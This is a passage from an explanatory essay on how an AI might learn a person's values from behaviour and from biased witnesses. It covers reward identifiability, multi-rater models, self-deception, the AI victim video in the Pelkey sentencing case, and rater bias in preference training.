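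| Assumed share of flattering husbands | Chance that she was generous |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |

The husband's answer is the same in all three rows, so the AI has to learn what share of husbands flatter their wives from another source, such as studies that compare husbands' descriptions with independent evidence. More witnesses would not settle the matter if they might all flatter her in the same way, although statistical models of several raters can help when the raters' errors differ.

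### Differences that behaviour never shows

Even if the AI knew exactly how the woman turned her goals into actions, it might be unable to settle on one reward function, because several could lead to the same behaviour. Researchers call such a reward function partially identifiable. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out which differences between reward functions remain hidden under the most common behavioural models.

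Different values can lead to the same behaviour when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the woman's mother answers half of her calls, and the other half go to an answering machine. If the woman loves talking to her mother, a conversation might be worth 10 points to her and leaving a message 0. If she calls out of duty and dreads the conversation, the message might be worth 10 and the conversation 0. A call is worth 5 points on average in both cases, so she would call equally often.

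Different sets of values can also lead to the same choices when their effects fall on different days. Suppose a woman gives tomorrow 90 per cent as much weight as today, and is deciding whether to visit her mother this evening. An AI could add 90 points to its estimate of her pleasure in the visit and subtract 100 for being tired the next day. Since 100 points tomorrow count as 90 today, the two changes cancel and her predicted choices stay the same.

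An AI that assumes she always chose the best option learns even less. If she always phoned her mother rather than visiting or writing, the AI can infer that she preferred phoning, but not whether she would rather visit or write once she can no longer phone.

Many hidden differences are harmless as long as circumstances stay the same. If the AI only had to decide whether to place the Sunday call, it would do equally well whether it attributed the call to love or to duty. Skalse and Abate show that, under Boltzmann rationality, all reward functions that fit the behaviour rank every course of action in the same order, provided that the model is right and the situation does not change.

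Two explanations that fit the same behaviour can lead to different predictions when the situation changes. If the mother gets a mobile phone and always answers it, a call is worth 10 points to a woman who loves the conversation and nothing to one who dreads it. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a figure moves around a slippery grid and often slides diagonally. Two reward functions both make it head right, but once the floor is no longer slippery, one still makes it head right and the other makes it head left.

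They prove that, even if the new situation differs only slightly from the old one, a reward function can fit the old behaviour perfectly and be as wrong as possible in the new situation. This is the worst case, and an algorithm may well find a better one. But the family can't rely on that guarantee of harmlessness, because nearly all their questions concern situations the woman was never in.

### How a slightly wrong model misleads

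No behavioural model describes a real person exactly, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. Under Boltzmann rationality, misjudging how careful someone is does little harm, because it makes all the scores larger or smaller together and leaves their order unchanged.

Misjudging her patience can be much worse. Suppose the AI assumes that the woman gives tomorrow 90 per cent of today's weight, when the true figure is 80 per cent. Adding 90 points to the evening visit today and subtracting 100 tomorrow no longer cancels out, because tomorrow's 100 points are worth only 80 to her today. The visit therefore looks 10 points better than it should. If the AI had added 900 points and subtracted 1,000, the visit would look 100 points better. Her behaviour doesn't limit the size of such adjustments, so even a tiny error about her patience could outweigh everything else the AI had learned.

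These are also worst cases. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors, but better models reduced them. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, even though a nearly correct model does not guarantee small errors.

Patience is also a trait that the standard models get wrong. They assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but people often change their minds as a cost gets closer. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it costs 1 point, exercising costs 16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. The person gives full weight to what happens now, half to the next step and a third to the one after:

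- Before she buys the membership, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys it.
- Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

An AI that assumed constant discounting might conclude that she likes owning a membership card. Skalse and Abate prove that even if the AI knew how she discounted the future, it generally could not find the best course of action for her from behaviour alone. It is also unclear what "best" means here, because the mistake may have been going home or buying the membership.

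### Could an AI borrow the assumptions people already share?

People judge each other's wishes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. For example, almost everyone would reject the idea that the woman phoned her mother because she hated phoning her and always did what she hated.

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People mostly agree about when someone is angry, and that being drunk impairs judgement. An AI could therefore extract the assumptions people already use and apply them to anyone, instead of working out the right ones from first principles.

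A commenter in the same discussion objects that this is no easier than the original problem, because the way people work out each other's wishes is just as unidentifiable as the wishes themselves. People can also misjudge each other's wishes. If the husband is wrong about what his wife wanted, an AI that only copies his way of judging her will copy his mistake.

Armstrong replies that an AI could look at how a person thinks as well as what she does. In his example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and stays in, though Bob is betting confidently and could just have a stronger one. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may love Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. She does the same thing in both cases, but her reasoning is different.

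In a human, Armstrong would look for the mental models of a situation in which the person labels some outcomes as better than others. The commenter considers this the most promising approach, but doubts that neuroscience can do it soon. Someone would also have to decide which labels are the person's own. For example, when the woman imagined what her mother would like, her brain represented her mother's wishes as well as her own.

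The objection is correct that extracting shared assumptions itself requires assumptions. But the proposal can still be useful, because developers can build some in, and a language model trained on human writing has presumably picked up many already. For an AI that relies on witnesses, a more practical worry is that people also share errors. If it learns to judge people as humans do, it may also learn to believe stereotypes and to think too well of those it is told to like.

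The woman's messages show only some of her reasoning. If the AI can assume she wasn't joking, it can learn more about why she called from "I'd better ring or she'll sulk" than from a list of calls.

### Inferring one value from another

Even an AI that interprets behaviour correctly will have no behaviour to observe for most of what a person cares about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that an AI can fill many of these gaps because people value some things as a means to others. For example, we can infer that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom without seeing him run from one, because he presumably values his health and a scorpion threatens it.

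The proposal is to calculate the value of an outcome from two parts:

value of an outcome = its value for its own sake + the difference the person expects it to make to other things she values

Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 points and not having it at 0. She believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 15 to 5 per cent. The vaccination is then worth 10 points to her, even if it has no other benefit. If she believed she was immune, it would be worth nothing.

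If an AI sees Miriam get vaccinated, it can also infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and then predict that she will stay away from a sick colleague. An algorithm that only gave vaccination a high score would not make that prediction. De Font-Reaulx argues that ordinary reward functions lose this information because they record how much a person values something but not why.

This inference relies on the person's own reasons, so the AI doesn't have to assume that she is typical, as it would with an inference from Schwartz's circle. This kind of reasoning could also help with decisions that no record covers. For example, if the woman in the coma cared most about living independently and believed that a treatment would leave her dependent on others, she would probably have valued the treatment less.

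The method extends what an AI knows about a person's basic goals, but cannot identify those goals alone. Miriam may have got vaccinated to protect herself or to protect her elderly mother, and the AI needs other evidence or a prior to tell which. Reasoning about means and ends also cannot show how a person would trade two basic goals against each other, such as whether the woman in the coma would have put her mother's comfort ahead of her own savings if she valued both for their own sake.

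Even when an AI correctly identifies a person's reasons, one of them may be a mistaken belief. De Font-Reaulx describes a smoker who wants to smoke only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. An AI that knew this could separate his mistake from his values. It would still have to decide whether to help him do what he wants now or what he would want if he knew the facts, and de Font-Reaulx leaves that question open.

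## Can several accounts be combined so that their biases cancel?

An AI that cannot tell whether the woman's husband is flattering her can also ask her friends. Averaging their answers reduces errors that differ from one witness to the next, but not errors that they all make. More elaborate models can estimate each witness's accuracy if the witnesses' errors are unrelated. If the errors are related, these models can treat a shared error as the truth.

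### What averaging removes

Suppose researchers study many people and ask several informants how much each person values benevolence. Each informant's report is the sum of four parts:

report = true value + shared bias + the informant's own slant + noise

The shared bias is an error that everyone describing a person makes, perhaps because they all believe a flattering story she tells about herself. It depends on who is being described, so another woman's friends may all underrate her. An informant's own slant is a lasting error that other informants don't share, such as a husband's habit of assuming his wife is like him. Noise is the part of an informant's answer that would change if they answered again next week.

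Suppose the four parts are unrelated and have variances of 1, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. These figures are invented, but they show how each part behaves. One informant's report then has a total variance of 2, and its correlation with the true value is 1 ÷ √2, or .71. Averaging the reports of n informants divides the variance of the slants and the noise by n, but leaves the shared bias as large as before:

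correlation with the true value = 1 ÷ √(1 + 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ n)

| Number of informants | Correlation with the true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | .71 |
| 3 | .82 |
| 4 | .83 |
| 10 | .87 |
| Unlimited | .89 |

The fourth informant adds little, and no number of informants can raise the average's correlation with the true value above .89. The average also looks more accurate than it is. With ten informants its reliability is .94, so ten other people from the same circle would produce almost the same average. If the informants shared no bias, that reliability would imply a correlation of .97 with the true value, but the actual correlation is .87.

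Asking more people helps more than asking the husband more questions. Even an endless questionnaire would remove only the random error in his answers, so the correlation would not rise above .80. McCrae and Mõttus (2019), in *What personality scales measure*, make the same point about personality tests. They estimate that real differences between people account for 42 per cent of the variance in a narrow trait score, the rater's lasting biases for 39 per cent, and random error for the rest.

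A witness from outside the circle can be as useful as several from inside it. If the AI averages a friend's report with an outsider's, which has slant and noise of the same size but not the circle's bias, that bias is halved. Its variance falls to a quarter, and the correlation rises to .83. The two reports together are as good as reports from four friends who share the bias. The sister who stopped speaking to the woman ten years ago could be useful for this reason, although she may have a strong bias of her own.

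### When three witnesses are enough

A plain average gives every witness the same weight. Eid, Geiser and Koch (2025), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Multiple Rater Data*, explain that this works well when witnesses differ mainly in how they use the rating scale. If they see different parts of a person's life, different weights may work better. To choose those weights, the AI needs to know how accurate each kind of witness is, which it can sometimes work out without knowing anyone's true values.

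Suppose 1,000 women are each described by their husband, a friend from school and a friend from work. Let h be the correlation between the husbands' reports and the women's true values, and let s and w be the same correlation for school friends and work friends. If the reports are correlated only because they all reflect the women's true values, the correlation between any two groups' reports is the product of those groups' correlations with the true values. For husbands and school friends, it is h times s.

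With two kinds of witness, this isn't enough. If husbands' and school friends' reports correlate at .42, h and s could be .70 and .60, or .84 and .50. Adding the work friends settles it. If their reports correlate at .35 with the husbands' and .30 with the school friends', then:

h² = (h × s) × (h × w) ÷ (s × w) = .42 × .35 ÷ .30 = .49

So h, the correlation between the husband's account and the true value, is .70. The same method gives .60 for school friends and .50 for work friends. The best combination of the three accounts gives the husband about twice as much weight as the work friend, and correlates with the true value at .81. The AI can use these weights for a woman who was not in the study if her witnesses are like those in the study.

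The calculation gives only the square of h, so its result would be the same if all three kinds of witness reported the opposite of the truth. The AI has to assume that they don't, just as it has to assume that people don't always do what they want least.

It also has to assume that the witnesses' errors are independent once the true value is fixed. Among women who value benevolence equally, those whose husbands overrate them must be as likely as the others to be overrated by their friends. Replication Index's *Attacking Unhelpful Psychometricians* (2022) illustrates this with thermometers. Taking someone's temperature under the arm does not change the reading in the ear, so if the two readings agree, it is probably because both reflect the person's actual temperature.

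Conversations between friends can distort these estimates. Suppose the school friends and work friends discuss the women with each other, and this raises the correlation between their reports from .30 to .45 without making either group more accurate. The same calculation now estimates accuracy at .57 for the husbands, .73 for the school friends and .61 for the work friends. The husbands are still the most accurate, but the AI would give their reports the least weight because they took no part in the discussions. The model's fit would not reveal the error, because a model with three unknowns can fit three correlations exactly.

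With a fourth kind of informant, the AI has six correlations from which to estimate four unknowns, so it might notice that two kinds agree suspiciously well. But it still could not detect a bias that all four share equally. With the variances used earlier, any two informants' reports correlate at .625. A model that assumes no shared bias fits these correlations perfectly but estimates each informant's accuracy at .79 instead of the true .71.

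Friends can make the same errors about someone without ever discussing her. Kenny (2021) describes PERSON, a model of how observers come to agree, named after its six components. Observers may agree because of what someone is really like, because her appearance brings the same stereotype to mind, or because they saw her do the same thing. The model uses a separate number for how much observers influence each other by talking.

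In Kenny's model, with its standard parameter values, two strangers' judgements of the same person correlate at .20, entirely because they share stereotypes about appearance. As observers see more of the person, the correlation approaches .40 and the stereotypes lose their influence. Kenny estimates that the stereotypes correlate at .36 with actual personality, so they are partly accurate. But a memorable event can mislead even people who know someone better, because in the model the shared meaning of a single act has six times the variance of the personality behind it. If two friends were both at a party where a woman gave her coat to a stranger, their agreement that she is generous may rest largely on that evening.

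### Trait, reputation and identity

Another approach includes the person's own account. Samuel McAbee and Brian Connelly proposed the trait-reputation-identity model in 2016. As Wihler, Blickle and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative approach to more nuanced estimates of personality–job–performance relations*, explain, it divides ratings of a person into four parts:

- Trait is what the person and the informants agree on.
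- Identity is what only the person sees in herself.
- Reputation is what the informants agree on but the person does not see.
- Each informant also has a view that nobody else shares.

The model treats these parts as unrelated and estimates them from patterns of agreement. Suppose informants' ratings correlate at .45 with one another but only at .35 with self-ratings. If everyone's ratings reflect the trait equally, the trait accounts for 35 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and reputation accounts for another 10 per cent in the informants' ratings. To separate identity from noise, researchers ask several questions about the same quality and look for consistent patterns in a person's own answers that don't appear in the informants' answers.

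Researchers disagree about how much reputation matters. McCrae and Mõttus report that informants agree with one another only about as well as they agree with the person, which would limit how much reputation could matter. But in a study of 455 South Korean military cadets, each also rated by three fellow cadets, reputation was the best predictor of performance, according to University of Toronto's *Reputation is key to predicting performance*. Wihler and colleagues report that reputation was related to performance in 13 of the 20 relationships the study estimated, and the trait part in only four.

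However, some of those outcomes were ratings, so reputation may have influenced them directly. Wihler and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of job-performance ratings in which individual raters' quirks explained 62 per cent of the variance, while general performance and its separate dimensions explained only 3 to 8 per cent. They also cite a study of people's motivation to engage in office politics for their own benefit, which is close to the value of power. In that study, only the trait part was related to career success. It is therefore unclear whether an AI should keep or discard what only informants see.

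Pringle and colleagues used an extended version of this model to study moral character, and found that the shared part was smaller than the person's own distinct view. Kara-Yakoubian reports that reputation also contributed much less than the person's own view. What the informants agreed on could therefore add little to what the person already saw.

People whom both sides considered moral tended to be more conscientious, honest and humble, and other people respected them more, though they did not necessarily make a better first impression. People whose moral reputation was better than the shared view would suggest placed less value on loyalty. This result is hard to explain, and other researchers would need to repeat it before an AI relied on it.

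Whether a quality ends up in the trait part or in identity depends partly on the questions. In *What defines Traits, Reputations, and Identity?*, Wiedenroth, Connelly and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaire items in two samples, one of 664 people with 1,615 informants and the other of 478 people with 1,434 informants. People and their informants agreed more on items about observable behaviour, such as yelling at people, and on items about feelings, such as often feeling blue. The agreement about feelings is surprising if Vazire is right that other people have trouble seeing them.

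Identity drew more on thoughts and on things that are hard to observe, such as believing that one is better than others. The items that contributed most to reputation differed between the samples, possibly because they used different kinds of informants. How flattering an item was also had inconsistent effects.

These results are discouraging for an AI trying to learn a person's values from witnesses. A value is largely about what someone wants and thinks is important, which means much of it may belong to identity, where informants cannot confirm it. The study did not test this well, though, because very few of the items were mainly about desires, according to *Interview with Anne Wiedenroth* in the European Journal of Personality.

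### Is the shared part true?

The model measures only agreement, so the part called the "trait" may not be what a person is really like. If the woman told a flattering story about herself and everyone believed it, the story would count as part of the trait. Wiedenroth suggests in the interview that flattering questions could increase agreement when informants' attitudes towards a person match her bias about herself.

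Comparing accounts does not expose a bias that they all share. McCrae and Mõttus describe studies in Estonia and the Czech Republic in which researchers subtracted informants' ratings from self-ratings to remove the truth and leave the biases. But subtraction also removes any bias common to both ratings, so the estimate that 42 per cent of a trait score reflects real differences could include some shared error.

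The remaining biases had the same structure as real personality. Someone who overrated how sociable a person was also tended to overrate how cheerful and active she was, because people know these qualities usually go together. An AI therefore can't recognise a biased account by looking for inconsistent answers. For example, a husband who wrongly believes his wife is generous may still give a believable description of a generous woman.

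The money game in the study by Pringle and colleagues is better evidence that what the accounts have in common is more than shared error, because believing a flattering story would not by itself make people give more. The respect shown to people both sides considered moral is weaker evidence, because people may respect someone because of a flattering story.

Michael Eid and others use models that take one account as a reference and describe how the others depart from it, rather than treating agreement as truth. *Structural Equation Modeling of Multiple Rater Data* presents one such model as a way to extend the trait-reputation-identity approach to several traits at once. If the woman had filled in a values questionnaire before her accident, an AI could use her answers as the reference. It could then check whether her husband rated her benevolence higher than her answers would predict, and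 whether he did the same for her other values.

Replication Index objects that this approach assumes one measure is valid instead of testing whether it is. It discusses intelligence tests, where a factor defined by a few reference tests mixes general ability with whatever is specific to those tests. By the same reasoning, a factor defined by the woman's own answers would mix her real values with her mistaken ideas about herself. The model still describes clearly how the accounts differ, but choosing a reference does not tell the family which account is right.

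Predicting a person's later choices may not settle the question either. Eid, Krumm and colleagues (2018), in *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*, discuss how models with one general part and several specific parts can become unidentifiable when used to predict an outcome. The trait-reputation-identity model has this form, so an AI might be unable to tell which part accounted for the person's choices.

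### Subtracting the informant's own values

When the AI knows what kind of bias to expect, it could try to remove it directly. Since informants tend to project, it could ask the husband about his own values and subtract their influence from his report. Suppose that, with all values in standard deviations:

report = 0.5 × the wife's value + 0.3 × the husband's value + noise

Suppose also that husbands' and wives' values correlate at .3. The AI doesn't know the wives' values, so it looks at how much husbands' reports rise with their own values:

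slope = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

Only 0.30 of this slope is projection. The other 0.15 arises because generous husbands tend to have generous wives and partly notice their wives' generosity. If the AI subtracts 0.45 times the husband's value, it removes this real information too, leaving 0.5 times the wife's value, minus 0.15 times the husband's, plus noise. Of two equally generous women, the one with the more generous husband would then get a lower estimate on average.

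If the reports have a variance of 1, they correlate with the wives' true values at .59 before this correction and only .51 after it. Even subtracting exactly 0.30 times the husband's value lowers the correlation, to .55, because his own values are a clue to hers. The best estimate from the two pieces of information is:

estimate of the wife's value = 0.57 × report + 0.04 × the husband's value

The AI should discount a husband's report on his wife for projection, but it should also expect her to resemble him, and here the two adjustments almost cancel. Suppose he is one standard deviation above average in benevolence and rates her one standard deviation above average. The best estimate of her benevolence is 0.61 standard deviations above average. The naive correction, which subtracts the full slope of husbands' ratings on their own values, gives only 0.31, even when rescaled to predict her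 value as well as it can. It would be right if husbands' and wives' values were unrelated, because the whole slope would then be projection.

Psychologists have had a similar problem when correcting personality tests for people's wish to look good. McCrae and Mõttus explain that measures of this wish almost always reflect real traits as well, so the correction can make a test less accurate.

To find the right correction, researchers need a measure of the wife's values that does not come from her husband. They could then separate the 0.5 from the 0.3 in couples who can still answer, as studies of assumed similarity do. An AI could apply the results to a husband's account of a wife who can't answer.

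The wives' own questionnaires would be the easiest measure to collect, but they contain errors too. If their reliability were .70, the estimate of projection would be about 0.35 instead of 0.30, because the analysis would attribute to the husband's values some of the influence of the wife's values that her questionnaire missed. If a couple shared a flattering story about the wife, the analysis would also count the husband's repetition of it as knowledge of her values.

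Measures of behaviour would be better, such as how much each woman gives to charity and how much she contributes in a money game. If the errors in these two measures are unrelated to each other and to the witnesses' errors, researchers can repeat the three-witness calculation with one witness's report and the two measures. Suppose husbands' reports correlate at .28 with charitable giving and .35 with contributions in the game, and the two measures correlate at .20 with each other. The accuracy of the husbands' reports is then √(.28 × .35 ÷ .20), or .70, regardless of how closely they agree with the friends' reports. Researchers would have to account for income, because richer women might give more in both cases without being more generous.

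## Whose version counts when the accounts disagree?

Some disagreements about a person's values would remain even if every witness had the facts right. Suppose a man who ran a small engineering firm for forty years has died. He often wrote in his letters that his family came first, but his three children say he valued work. They have inherited the firm and want to do what he would have wanted, so they ask an AI whether to keep it going or sell it and spend the money on his grandchildren.

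The letters are evidence of how he saw himself and of what he wanted his wife to believe. The children's accounts are evidence of how he spent the time they could observe and of what it was like to grow up with him. He and his children may also have meant different things by "family first". He may have meant paying for a house and three university degrees, while they meant being home for dinner.

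An AI could check some of this, such as how often he missed dinner, whether the family needed the money, and what he did once they no longer needed it. Suppose everyone accepts that he worked seventy hours a week, sincerely thought that nothing mattered more than his family, and kept the same hours for fifteen years after his last child had left home. The children could still dispute the letters. Schwartz defines a value as both a desirable goal and a guiding principle, and for this man family was a desirable goal but did not guide how much he worked. The remaining disagreement is about what it means to value something, and more evidence about him cannot settle it.

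### Four positions

One position is that the man's own word has authority. He knew what he was thinking when he left for the office, and his children could only guess. But the best argument for this view is about respect rather than accuracy. If other people can overrule what someone says he cares about, they can run his affairs by their own ideas and claim to be following his. People care about what a patient wanted before she fell ill for a similar reason. Saying that family comes first can also be a commitment, which a man's family can hold him to even when he falls short. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, discusses the related aim of having AI systems do what a person intends, and objects that intentions can be irrational or misinformed.

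Other people would give more weight to conduct. The man could write that family comes first without giving anything up, but he lost an evening at home whenever he stayed at the office, so his calendar records what he was willing to give up. Gabriel grants that an AI can observe behaviour directly, but points out that people can choose badly because of addiction or because they don't know the consequences. Gabriel also quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity or hope may become reconciled to having less. If the man grew up poor and never imagined a job that let him go home at five, his hours are weaker evidence of what he would have chosen freely.

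Values may also belong partly to relationships, in which case no single profile is the true one. The man may have been patient with his apprentices, stern with his son and tender with his daughter, just as a person's chat logs can give a different profile for each friend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support part of this view. They object that common methods of learning what people want treat preferences as fixed, complete and independent of context and of other people. This leaves it unclear what an AI should do when someone's preferences conflict between contexts. They propose that an AI follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. But this proposal is about how AI should behave, and people could still have values they carry from one relationship to the next. The children also need a single answer, because selling the firm would affect both the apprentices and the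 grandchildren.

According to the last position, the values that count are those the man would have endorsed after reflection. This avoids holding him to his mistakes. If he believed that his children didn't mind his absence, he might have changed his mind on learning that they did. Gabriel objects that an AI could not then rely on observation alone, because it would have to correct the preferences it observes. Someone has to choose those corrections. The man could also still have bad goals after reflection, if Hume was right that a person can know all the facts, reason well and still have any goal, including harming himself or others. Some philosophers reply that reason rules out worthless goals, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but they don't agree on which goals it requires.

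### When a person deceives himself

Suppose a competitor once offered to buy the firm for enough money to support the family for life. The man refused, and wrote to his wife that he was doing it for the children. If he was deceiving himself, an AI that took his word would repeat his mistake.

Suppose a man's letters to his wife say that family matters most to him, but work often keeps him away from his children. Those who treat him as the authority on what he considers important, though not on why he acts as he does, could say that he values his family most and fails to live up to it. Someone who goes by conduct would say that he values work most and doesn't know it. The relational view, which lets his values differ between relationships, could let him off too easily by calling him a family man to his wife and a working man to his children. The reflective view, which goes by what he would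 accept on reflection, depends on whether he would ever admit the truth, and people who deceive themselves can be good at explaining away facts.

His conduct seems the best guide to his motives here, as long as he had a real choice. A single refusal to sell is not enough to establish them, because he may have feared that the buyer would dismiss his staff. If he also skipped family birthdays that fell on his days off, it is harder to believe that he worked for his family's sake. Whether he still "really" valued them depends on what we mean by valuing someone.

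### Old letters record old values

Letters show at most what someone valued when he wrote them. An AI can allow for this by dating its evidence, but it would still have to determine which period's values should count.

Those who trust the man's word would normally go by his latest statement, as courts do with wills, unless illness or pressure had produced it. Those who trust his conduct would look at his last years, when he collected his grandchildren from school every day. But he had retired by then, so he may have come to value family more or may have had nothing else to do. A change in his values would be more likely if he had started leaving work early before he retired. He had also become a grandfather. On the relational view, that role has its own demands, so the school run may show little about how he had valued his own children.

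The reflective view has the most trouble with changes in a person's values. The man could have thought equally carefully about the same facts at thirty-five and at seventy-five, and endorsed a different life each time. Defenders of the view would need a reason to prefer one of these verdicts, and it couldn't be that he knew more when he was older.

### Values that were never tested

The man never had to choose between saving his firm and caring for a seriously ill child. Gabriel notes that behaviour is informative only about choices people actually face, so it is a poor guide to rare situations such as emergencies, which can matter a great deal morally. His promise that he would have given up the firm is more direct evidence, but the man never had to keep it.

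There may be no answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise models that assume a person can rank any two outcomes, because some values may not be comparable on one scale. If the man had never weighed the firm against a child's health, he may have had two strong values and no settled ranking of them. Reflection might have produced a ranking, but which one could have depended on how someone put the choice to him.

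An AI should then tell the children that he left the question open, and describe the most similar choices he did make. If he once closed the firm for a week when his daughter had appendicitis, that is worth knowing, though giving up a week's work is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up his livelihood.

### Good people, deep down

When an AI asks a man's children what he really valued, they may describe what they think he should have valued. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested how people decide what belongs to someone's "true self". Participants were more likely to see behaviour as part of the true self if they considered it morally good rather than bad, and their own moral values influenced these judgments. For example, when a man was attracted to other men but believed that homosexuality was wrong, liberals were more likely to see the attraction as part of his true self, while conservatives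 were more likely to see the belief that way.

If the observers had followed a fixed rule, such as counting convictions but not urges, they would have given the same answer whatever their politics. Their answers differed by politics, which suggests that they chose whichever part of the man they approved of.

The same tendency affects judgements about values. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) builds on earlier findings that people's beliefs about what someone values, and whether he has been weak-willed, depend on whether they approve of what he does. Its five experiments suggest that this happens because people believe a person's true self is good. A daughter who disapproves of her father's long hours might therefore say that he valued family but was weak, while a colleague who admires hard work might see no weakness.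 Their disagreement would seem to be about the father's mind, but it could reflect their own moral views.

Testimony about what someone really valued is therefore likely to lean towards the witness's idea of a good person. This differs from projection, because a witness can credit someone with a virtue the witness lacks. It also doesn't require liking the person, since participants showed the same bias when judging people they had only read about. The bias may be weaker in relatives, who have years of evidence to go on. But if all three children believe that family should come first, their accounts would lean in the same direction, and averaging them would not remove the bias.

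In this example, the children said that their father valued work, which goes against that tendency and makes their account more convincing. Suppose the family agrees on what counts as putting family first, and half of such fathers do so while the other half put work first. Among children whose fathers put family first, 90 per cent say so. Among children whose fathers put work first, 60 per cent still say that deep down it was family. An answer of "family" then raises the chance that the father put family first from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent, while an answer of "work" raises the chance that he put work first from 50 per cent to 80 per cent. These figures are invented, and children who resent their father could err the other way.

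The tendency also affects how people describe change. Cognition and Culture's *Is there really no such thing as the true self?* discusses research in which people attributed changes for the better to the true self, as when a violent drunk becomes a model citizen. Readers of *A Christmas Carol* may likewise feel that the generous Scrooge is the real one, although he was a miser for most of his life. If the father grew gentler in old age, his children might say he had always been gentle. An AI that believed them would read his later values into his early letters.

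The reflective view is the most vulnerable to this bias. A dead man cannot reflect, so someone else has to say what he would have concluded, and that person's own idea of what is good can easily influence the answer.

### The words given to Christopher Pelkey

In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, aged 37, in a road-rage confrontation. At the sentencing in Arizona on 1 May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of him addressed Horcasitas. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the script, in which "Pelkey" said that he believed in forgiveness and that the two men could probably have been friends in another life.

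Wales distinguished her own wishes from her brother's. *After an Arizona man was shot* (Kim, 2025) quotes her as saying that she did not forgive Horcasitas ("I'm not there yet") but could hear her brother's voice in her head forgiving him. In ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*, she says it was important not to make him say what she was feeling. The judge, Todd Lang, remarked that the family had demanded the maximum sentence. The script therefore did not simply repeat her own feelings, which is evidence against her having projected them onto her brother.

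Wales's "not there yet" does not rule out the true-self bias. It suggests that she saw forgiveness as something to work towards, and people can attribute what they admire to someone else's true self even if they can't manage it themselves. Kim reports that she was torn between saying what she felt and what she thought the judge would want to hear, and she told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant the video to sway him. None of this shows that she was wrong about her brother, whose motto, she said, was to love God and love others.

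Lang said that he loved the video, felt that the forgiveness was genuine, and hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. But nobody could have asked Pelkey what sentence he wanted, and a person can forgive someone and still want him to serve the longest possible term. Wales chose to leave sentencing out of the script. Lang then imposed 10.5 years, the maximum and more than the prosecutors had requested.

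On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales and her brother, the victim, were close and because it was consistent with a statement he had written, which another brother read in court. The judges said the video presented thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister" and erased the "interpretive distance" between the family's belief and his own opinions. The likeness had said it was an AI recreation, but it had also called the video a true representation of him. The judges held that no disclaimer could cure that.

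The ruling was about fairness to Horcasitas, so it doesn't settle whether Wales described her brother correctly. Evidence that didn't come from her would help settle that. The statement her brother wrote is a start, but it would be stronger evidence if it described him forgiving someone who had hurt him than if it only praised forgiveness. His phone might also contain messages he sent after someone had wronged him.

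Wales had collected 48 statements from people who knew him, including a schoolteacher and soldiers he had served with. If people who had never met each other described particular grudges he had let go, before anyone mentioned forgiveness to them, that would be much better evidence of his values than their approval of the finished video. Several of them could also have separately written what they thought he would say to Horcasitas. If only those who admired forgiveness wrote that he would forgive him, their scripts would be better evidence of their own values than of his.

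Such tests might show that Pelkey usually forgave people, but he never had the chance to forgive someone for killing him. If we judge his values by what he said, we might accept the script because of the faith he professed. If we judge them by his conduct, we can say only that he forgave smaller wrongs. On the reflective view, the script is a guess at a conclusion he never reached.

Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing. The words would be just as good a guide to her brother's values as they were in his voice, but it would be clear that the account was hers.

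## How should a value-learning system treat biased observers?

Suppose the family's AI asks three people how much the woman cared about those close to her. Her husband rates her 1.2 standard deviations above the average person, her friend from school rates her 0.9 above, and the sister who stopped speaking to her ten years ago rates her 0.9 below. All three may be biased, and the AI could deal with this in at least five ways.

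| Policy | What it assumes about the witnesses | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average the accounts | Their errors are unrelated and cancel out | +0.40 |
| Weight witnesses by past reliability | Those who were right before are right now | +0.68 |
| Correct for a slant the developer specifies | The developer knows how each witness errs | +0.23 |
| Correct for a slant learned from data | They err like similar witnesses in other families | +0.70 |
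| Keep several explanations open | The true explanation is on the AI's list | About +1.05 or about −0.9 |

The figures are hypothetical and leave out the usual adjustment towards the average. But they show that an AI can draw very different conclusions from the same three answers, depending on what it assumes about the people who gave them.

### Averaging and weighting

Averaging witnesses' accounts is simple and doesn't require the AI to know anything about the witnesses, but it leaves their shared errors in place. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same problem in people who rate language models' answers. If working conditions push many raters in the same direction, a model trained on their ratings is likely to learn the error, and more data does not reliably remove it.

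In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) simulated raters who tended to prefer answers signed with certain kinds of names. Standard training treated every vote as evidence of quality, so a language model that had used the favoured and unfavoured kinds of names equally often ended up using the favoured kind 96 per cent of the time.

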